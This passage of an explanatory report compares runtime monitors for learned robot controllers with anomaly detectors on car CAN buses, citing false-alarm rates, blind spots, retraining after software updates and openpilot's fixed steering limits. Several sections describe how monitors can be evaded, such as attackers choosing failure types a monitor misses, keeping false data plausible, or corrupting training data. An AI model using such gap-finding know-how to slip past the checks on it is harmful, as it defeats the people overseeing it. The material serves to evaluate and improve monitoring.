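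The argument holds only if a failure changes something the monitor measures, and the change is larger than those in successful runs. The sideways drift in the ring task did not change anything that logpZO measures. In the tests with the green or crumpled towel, the changes caused by failure were often no larger than those in successful runs, because the new conditions had already pushed the scores of successful runs above the threshold.

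### Filtering out harmless novelty

One way to reduce such false alarms is to have a second program judge whether an anomaly matters. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, built a monitor called FIDeL that does this in three steps:

1. It compares each camera image with stored demonstrations, finds the most similar moment, and computes an anomaly score and a map of the unusual regions.
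2. It applies thresholds that vary with the stage of the task and the part of the image.
3. If enough of the image is unusual, it passes the current image, a normal image from the same stage, the map and a description of the task to a vision-language model, a neural network that handles both pictures and text. The model decides whether the anomaly is harmless or a failure.

A monitor should flag failures, such as a spilled cup, but not harmless changes, such as a person walking past in the background. To test this distinction, Rolland and colleagues recorded ten household and industrial tasks with a remotely operated robot. They also tested FIDeL on a learned controller performing a soldering task.

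FIDeL's first step alone was somewhat better than FAIL-Detect's logpZO at separating anomalies from normal images, with an AUC of 70.5% against 65.2% on the ten recorded tasks and 86.7% against 82.6% on soldering. These figures count harmless anomalies as correct detections. When the team counted these anomalies as normal, the share of normal soldering images that the unfiltered detector did not flag fell by 23 percentage points. With the filter, FIDeL flagged 85.8% of failure images and left 74.8% of the others unflagged.

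One in four images without a failure raised an alarm. This rate is per image, not per run. If a monitor checked ten images a second, it would raise about 2.5 false alarms a second on average, though many would probably belong to the same event.

The filter also introduces errors, because it sometimes cancels a correct alarm. It can't recover a failure that the detector missed, because it can only cancel alarms. Rolland and colleagues show a soldering run in which the filter removed many false alarms but added a few missed failures. The filter also takes considerable computing power, and frequent alarms slow the monitor down, especially in a new setting, where the detector is likely to raise the most alarms.

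Some failures never reach the filter. If a robot presses buttons in the wrong order, each image may still closely match some moment in a normal demonstration. FIDeL looks for the best match anywhere in the task, which helps when a robot works more slowly than usual but makes these mistakes hard to detect.

The surgical study is another reason not to rely too heavily on a vision-language model's judgement. Huang and colleagues gave one a description of the task and possible failures, then had it detect failures on its own. It caught 20.3% of failures with the fixed camera and 17.8% with the wrist camera. In the ring task, it also wrongly flagged 13 of 20 successful runs with the wrist camera. FIDeL's model has an easier task because the detector has already marked the suspicious region. Both teams used small models, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might be more accurate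 but would probably be slower.

FIPER uses a simpler filter, which requires two signs before flagging a run, but it has a similar drawback. With separate thresholds for each time step, this requirement cuts the share of successful runs flagged from 95% to 35% but also lowers recall from 100% to 91%.

### How the errors compare with those on the CAN bus

Anomaly detectors on the bus and monitors for learned controllers make similar kinds of error. The figures below come from different measures, so their sizes can't be compared.

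| Situation | Learned controller | CAN bus |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is conspicuous | The surgical monitor caught all 40 failures with blood on the image | An autoencoder caught 99 to 100% of blocks with flooding |
| Something harmless is new | FAIL-Detect flagged nearly every successful run in some changed conditions | A one-class support vector machine flagged 52.4% of normal records from another journey |
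| The problem looks normal | The surgical monitor caught 20% of natural failures with the fixed camera | CANet caught 2.9% of signal attacks on the CrySyS dataset at a fixed threshold |

Robots and cars both encounter harmless conditions, such as a green towel or a snowy mountain road, that produce data the training recordings didn't contain. More varied recordings can help in both fields, but broadening what counts as normal also makes real problems easier to miss.

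A failure on familiar input is like a masquerade attack because each item looks normal when the detector examines it alone. The most promising remedy in both cases is to check whether related inputs fit together. CANet looks for a false signal that doesn't fit related signals, and the surgical monitor looks for images that don't fit the robot's commands. Each can detect a contradiction between two normal-looking inputs, but only if it receives both.

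The source of a detector's data matters as much as its method. A bus detector that uses only timing can't detect a change in the data bytes, and the surgical monitor with a fixed camera missed every dropped ring. But a developer with only normal recordings might not discover such a blind spot.

The comparison fails when someone chooses the inputs. Suppose a monitor catches 19 of 20 equally common types of failure and always misses the other one. If failures occur by chance, it catches 95% of them, but an attacker who knows about the gap can use the missed type every time, and the monitor then catches none. Failures caused by weather or worn parts aren't chosen to evade the monitor, so recall measured on them can remain a fair guide as long as conditions stay similar. Recall measured on past attacks gives much less assurance about the next attack.

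Attackers can also target systems that use cameras. Some of the images that Guérin and colleagues used were altered on purpose to fool the neural network. If someone tampered with the camera or the scene, a monitor for a learned controller would face the same problem as a car-network detector.

Natural failures also tend to leave evidence. A dropped nut stays on the table, where the camera can show it, and no one is trying to hide it. An attacker on the bus, by contrast, can try to keep the false data plausible throughout the attack. Related signals may still reveal the attack, unless the attacker falsifies them too.

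Attacks on cars are very rare, but controllers failed in 11% to 71% of runs in the three simulated tasks used to test FIPER. If a monitor's error rates stay the same, a larger share of its alarms will be false when failures are rarer, so a monitor that is useful for a poor controller could become a nuisance once the controller is good enough to deploy. At FIPER's average error rates, about 46% of alarms would be correct if a quarter of all runs failed, but fewer than 3% would be correct if only one run in 100 failed.

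## Could a detector on the bus itself watch a learned controller?

A detector on the CAN bus could only partly monitor a learned controller. It could detect some of the controller's erratic commands and some of the false data that other units send to the controller. It would mostly miss cases where the controller misreads the road and responds with ordinary commands. No public study appears to have tested a bus detector trained only on normal traffic on a learned controller's own failures, so the evidence is indirect.

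### What crosses the bus

Software can operate the steering, accelerator and brakes in most cars made since 2016, according to the documentation of *opendbc*, a software library for communicating with cars. The commands often travel as CAN frames, alongside frames carrying wheel speeds, steering angles, pedal positions and status messages.

For *OpenLKA*, Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025) recorded this traffic in production cars, mostly while lane keeping assistance was steering. They list six makes whose messages they decoded. All six broadcast data on steering and the car's motion, but the team could read lane detection results in only four.

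Camera images normally don't travel over the bus, because it is too slow for them. Classic CAN carries at most a million bits a second, so a single uncompressed colour image of 1,280 by 720 pixels, or about 22 million bits, would occupy it for about 22 seconds. The values inside the neural network normally stay in the computer that runs it. Weather and surrounding traffic can't be read directly from bus data either, as *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) points out.

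A modern car also has more than one bus. Hellemans, Hamborg and colleagues (2026), in *CarDS*, recorded 397 million CAN messages and 181 million Ethernet messages from a 2020 electric car with ten CAN buses and six Ethernet links. A detector that reads only CAN would miss nearly a third of those messages. A detector on just one of the ten buses might receive the steering command but not the signals needed to interpret it.

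### Ordinary commands on a misread road

Suppose a steering network mistakes a reflection on a flooded road for a lane marking and steers gently towards it. The car turns, so the steering angle and wheel speeds agree with the command. The bus traffic looks like that of a car following a slight bend in the road.

The bus may still carry one useful clue, the driver-assistance system's own report of whether it has found the lane. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how complete that report is, using 39,800 seconds of difficult driving from OpenLKA in 13 car models from three manufacturers. They compared the report with the confidence of a separate vision network that watched the same road through its own camera.

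Nobody can say for certain whether the lane markings were recognisable in a given second, so the team treated this as a hidden state and estimated it from three imperfect signs: the car's reported status, the second network's confidence, and whether the driver soon steered hard. By this estimate, lane perception was degraded in 13% of seconds. The car reported the lane as "not detected" in 47% of those seconds and in 16% of the others.

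The car never reported a problem in half of the periods when the second network's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds. In the other half, the median delay before the report was zero seconds.

These figures depend heavily on the second network, which can also be wrong. The estimated hidden state closely follows that network's confidence. In a direct count, the car reported a problem in 45% of the seconds when that confidence was low, nearly the same as the estimate. The estimate also assumes that errors in the three signs are independent. If glare or rain tends to confuse both cameras at once, the car's report may be less than 47% complete.

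The driver's steering is also on the bus, so a detector could look for corrections. Yang and colleagues found that a hard steering input followed 27% of the seconds in which the car reported no problem but the second network's confidence was low, compared with 6% of the seconds in which neither indicated a problem. However, the difference disappeared once the team accounted for how sharply the road curved, so a detector that relied on these inputs would mostly detect bends.

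Combining the clues helps only a little. If an alarm followed either a "not detected" report or a hard steering input, and the two erred independently, then

share of degraded seconds with an alarm = 1 − (1 − 0.47) × (1 − 0.29) ≈ 62%

share of other seconds with an alarm = 1 − 0.84 × 0.94 ≈ 21%

By the time the driver makes a correction, though, the driver has already noticed the problem.

The missed cases can matter. Sometimes the car reported no problem while the second network's confidence was low and the driver was barely steering. Over the next three seconds, the car's position in its lane varied about 60% more than when the two systems agreed. But degraded perception doesn't always lead to a failure, and the study did not count crashes.

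Carmakers could put better information on the bus. The one Honda model in the study reported 79% of degraded seconds, compared with 46% for Toyota and 44% for Hyundai, with fewer false reports. Honda broadcasts a continuous probability that its system has found the lane, while Toyota broadcasts only a few display states. A carmaker could likewise broadcast the anomaly score of a monitor that reads the camera images, but the bus would then only carry the result of detection done elsewhere.

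### Erratic commands

A bus detector has a better chance if the controller's commands are unusual. For example, if the requested steering angle swings left and right several times a second, a detector that reads the data bytes could flag the pattern, provided nothing similar occurred in the training recordings. If the controller's computer crashes or becomes overloaded, its frames may stop or arrive late, and a timing rule for overdue messages could detect this without reading their contents.

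Tests on attacks are only weak evidence that a detector on the bus could watch a learned controller. CANet could flag replayed signal values because they were inconsistent with related signals. An erratic controller may not cause such an inconsistency, because the car carries out its commands and the steering angle and wheel speeds change together as they would in any other swerve. The detector has to recognise that the movement itself is odd.

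An unusual movement can also be correct. A controller that swerves around a child may produce a steering pattern that never occurred in the normal recordings. The detector can't tell this swerve from a malfunction without knowing what is in front of the car, and if its alarm made the car abandon the swerve, the car could hit the child.

### False data that reaches the controller

Learned controllers may use bus data as input, such as the car's speed or current steering angle. If another unit sends a false speed, the controller may compute the wrong command even though it works as designed. A bus detector is best suited to this case because it was designed to find false messages. It would also help if the false speed came from a broken sensor rather than an attacker. How much it helps depends on its recall, which is often poor when false messages keep their normal timing.

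Two groups have attacked cars that can drive themselves, but neither measured how false data affects a learned controller in a moving car. In *CAN-MIRGU*, Rajapaksha, Madzudzo and colleagues (2024) attacked an electric car with full autonomous driving capabilities on a closed proving ground. For safety, they switched the autonomous mode off and had trained drivers drive the car. Some attacks made the steering much too stiff or too loose. The team warns that a similar attack on a car driving itself could make it leave its lane.

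In *GEM-CAN*, Tavasoli, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2026) attacked their small electric vehicle while it was in autonomous mode but standing still. Flooding raised the bus load from 20% to 100% and delayed the steering lock by about 20 seconds. This shows that bus attacks can interfere with an automated vehicle's actuators, which is different from misleading its controller.

False data can also defeat the monitor. Runtime assurance hands control to a simpler controller before the system becomes unsafe, so its monitor must correctly estimate how close the system is to danger. In 2026, Al-Eryani proved that the safety guarantee can fail completely if too many of the monitor's measurements are corrupted, because a safe situation and a dangerous one can then produce exactly the same data. Any monitor that relies on those data must either interrupt some safe operation or miss some danger, however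 well it performed in tests.

The proof also gives a condition for keeping the guarantee. To tolerate any q corrupted measurements, the monitor must still be able to determine whether the system is safe after losing any 2q of its measurements. For example, a monitor needs three speed sensors to tolerate one false reading. If it has only two and their readings differ, it can't determine which is wrong, but with three it can use the two that match.

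The sensors must also be independent. In the CAN-MIRGU car, a single identifier carries the speeds of all four wheels, so for this purpose they are closer to one source than to four. Al-Eryani, studying mobile phone networks, found that a few measurements that an attacker can't reach can help more than many exposed ones. If the trusted measurements are sufficient on their own, the system's safety can be determined even if all the others are false. The exact numbers don't carry over to cars, but the principle is a reason not to rely on a monitor whose only source is the bus it checks.

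### Has anyone tested it?

Testing whether a detector on the bus can watch a learned controller would require a detector fitted to normal bus traffic, a learned controller driving the car, and a record of when that controller failed. Public datasets now contain each of these, but no published test appears to combine all three.

Many older recordings are unsuitable because they contain no controller to watch. In *LUFT-CAN*, Xin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare the widely used Car-Hacking dataset with their own recordings from a 2022 Tesla Model 3. The older dataset has 37 distinct identifiers and no driver-assistance control data, while the Tesla recordings have 270 and include such data. Two existing detectors they tried were much less accurate on the Tesla recordings.

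Their own detector trains only on normal traffic and looks for repeating patterns in the sequence of identifiers. In tests with attacks, it reached F1 scores of 97.1% on the Tesla and 96.7% on a 2024 LeapMotor C10. But all the attacks in their threat model inject extra messages. A wrong steering angle sent under the usual identifier at the usual time wouldn't change the sequence the detector reads, so these scores don't measure how well it would catch a controller's mistakes.

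| Recordings | Was the car driving or steering itself? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CAN-MIRGU | No, the autonomous mode was off | 26 real and 10 simulated attacks |
| GEM-CAN | In autonomous mode, but stationary during attacks | Flooding and false brake and steering messages |
| Xin and colleagues, Tesla and LeapMotor | The Tesla data include driver-assistance control messages | Injected messages |
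| OpenLKA | Lane keeping assistance was steering for most of the time | Lane-detection failures and disengagements |

GEM-CAN comes closest to a bus-security dataset with an automated driver. It has about 100,000 frames of normal autonomous operation. At 2,000 frames a second, that would be about 50 seconds of traffic, which is far too little to measure a low false-alarm rate.

OpenLKA is the most promising source for the missing test. It has 389 hours of bus traffic with matching video from 62 car models, including moments when lane detection failed or the system disengaged. The video could help researchers determine what went wrong without relying on the bus data. However, lane keeping systems are only partly learned controllers. They typically use a neural network to find the lane, but may use conventional software to steer.

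Even a good result on one car would be hard to generalise, because the same message can apparently mean different things in different cars. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the car model alone predicted much of the variation in lane-detection status, with an AUC of 0.73. Adding marking condition, lighting, speed and other driving conditions raised the AUC only to 0.80.

### How a software update changes what is normal

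A carmaker can replace a learned controller overnight. The new version may brake earlier, take bends more smoothly, send its commands at a different rate or add a status message that the detector has never processed. A detector trained on the old version could treat all of these changes as abnormal, even though none of them is a fault.

A small change can cause many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of normal one-second windows follow a bell curve and that 0.1% of them exceed the alarm threshold, causing 3.6 false alarms an hour. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, about 1.8% will exceed the threshold, causing 66 false alarms an hour. An update could also lower scores, for example by making the controller drive more smoothly, and a real problem may then stay below the old threshold.

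No published study seems to have measured a bus detector before and after such an update, but there is evidence on other kinds of change. Koltai and colleagues list differences in control-unit configuration and driving conditions among the reasons that normal traffic may shift after training. Tomlinson's detector for accelerator signals flagged half of the normal records from another journey, so such shifts can cause false alarms even without an update.

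Retraining can help. *On the Robustness of Signal Characteristic-Based Sender Identification* (2019) examined a method that recognises each control unit by the electrical characteristics of its signals. The model needed an update when the recordings changed from summer to winter. The system updated itself whenever its confidence in a unit fell below 0.8, using 16 recent frames from each unit. With these updates, it had no false positives and reached a classification probability of 99.98%. Training initially on the large winter dataset would also have been enough to recognise all the units without another update. The paper suggests that a workshop could instead update the model after a repair.

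That success may not carry over to a controller's behaviour. A control unit keeps its identity in cold weather, so the correct answer stays the same. A new controller may drive better or worse than the old one, and its traffic alone doesn't show which. A detector that retrained automatically on the new traffic could learn to treat a new fault as normal. An attacker could also exploit automatic retraining. Rajapaksha and colleagues cite research in which corrupted training data made a bus detector less accurate.

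A safer approach is to update the detector along with the controller. The carmaker could record normal traffic with the new controller in test cars, check that the controller drives well, and release a recalibrated detector at the same time. Test drives would have to cover enough weather and roads for every car model and software version, which makes frequent updates expensive. Rajapaksha and colleagues recorded 17 hours of normal driving in a single car, spread over six weeks to capture varied conditions and wear.

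### Fixed limits in openpilot

One deployed system avoids this problem by not learning what is normal. Openpilot, driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai, uses a neural network to help steer a car, and a small device called the panda connects it to the car's network. As the company explains in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the panda decides whether openpilot may send control messages on the CAN bus at all. It works as follows:

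1. The driver turns on cruise control, and the panda starts to allow control messages.
2. While openpilot is active, the panda restricts how it can use those messages, so that the car can't change course too quickly for the driver to react.
3. If the driver presses the brake pedal or cancels cruise control, the panda stops allowing control messages.

None of these rules depends on the neural network, so developers can replace the network without recalibrating the panda. However, comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* requires anyone who modifies the safety code in their own version of openpilot to keep all the safety tests and pass them.

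The same page bases the limits on ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, the international standards for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. At the strongest steering they allow, the car would take 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. If its sideways acceleration were constant, that would be

acceleration = 2 × distance / time² = 2 × 1 / 0.9² ≈ 2.5 metres per second squared

This leaves the driver little time. A car 1.85 metres wide in the middle of a 3.35-metre lane has 0.75 metres on each side. At that acceleration, it would reach the line in about 0.8 seconds without breaking the limit. A bus detector that checks one-second windows might not have finished its first window by then.

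Fixed limits and learned detectors fail in different situations:

| Situation | Fixed limits on commands | Detector trained on normal bus traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The controller requests steering beyond the limit | Block the command before it reaches the car | May raise an alarm after the car has received the command |
| The steering oscillates within the limits | Allow it | May raise an alarm if the training data contain nothing similar |
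| The controller steers gently the wrong way | Allow it | Probably raises no alarm |
| The controller fails to brake for an obstacle | Have no command to block | Probably raises no alarm |
| Another unit sends a false wheel speed | Don't address it | May raise an alarm if related signals disagree |
| The carmaker updates the controller | Still apply | May need new training and a new threshold |

The limits could prevent the most violent commands while the detector looks for false data and strange patterns. *On the Real-World Applicability of Automotive CAN Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) suggests a similar combination for security, with detection built on vehicle specifications and expert knowledge, and machine learning as an additional tool. The researchers trained simple decision trees to label single frames as normal or malicious, so that they could read the learned rules. Many of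 the rules relied on quirks of the datasets rather than meaningful signs of an attack. The results, which the researchers call preliminary, cover only classifiers that judge one frame at a time.

Openpilot's limits also depend on a driver to handle any command they allow. Comma.ai reasons that doing nothing is always a safe option when a driver supervises the system, because the driver can steer and brake. The panda can therefore block a command without replacing it. In a driverless car, blocking a steering command in the middle of a bend could cause a crash, so the car would also need a fallback controller.
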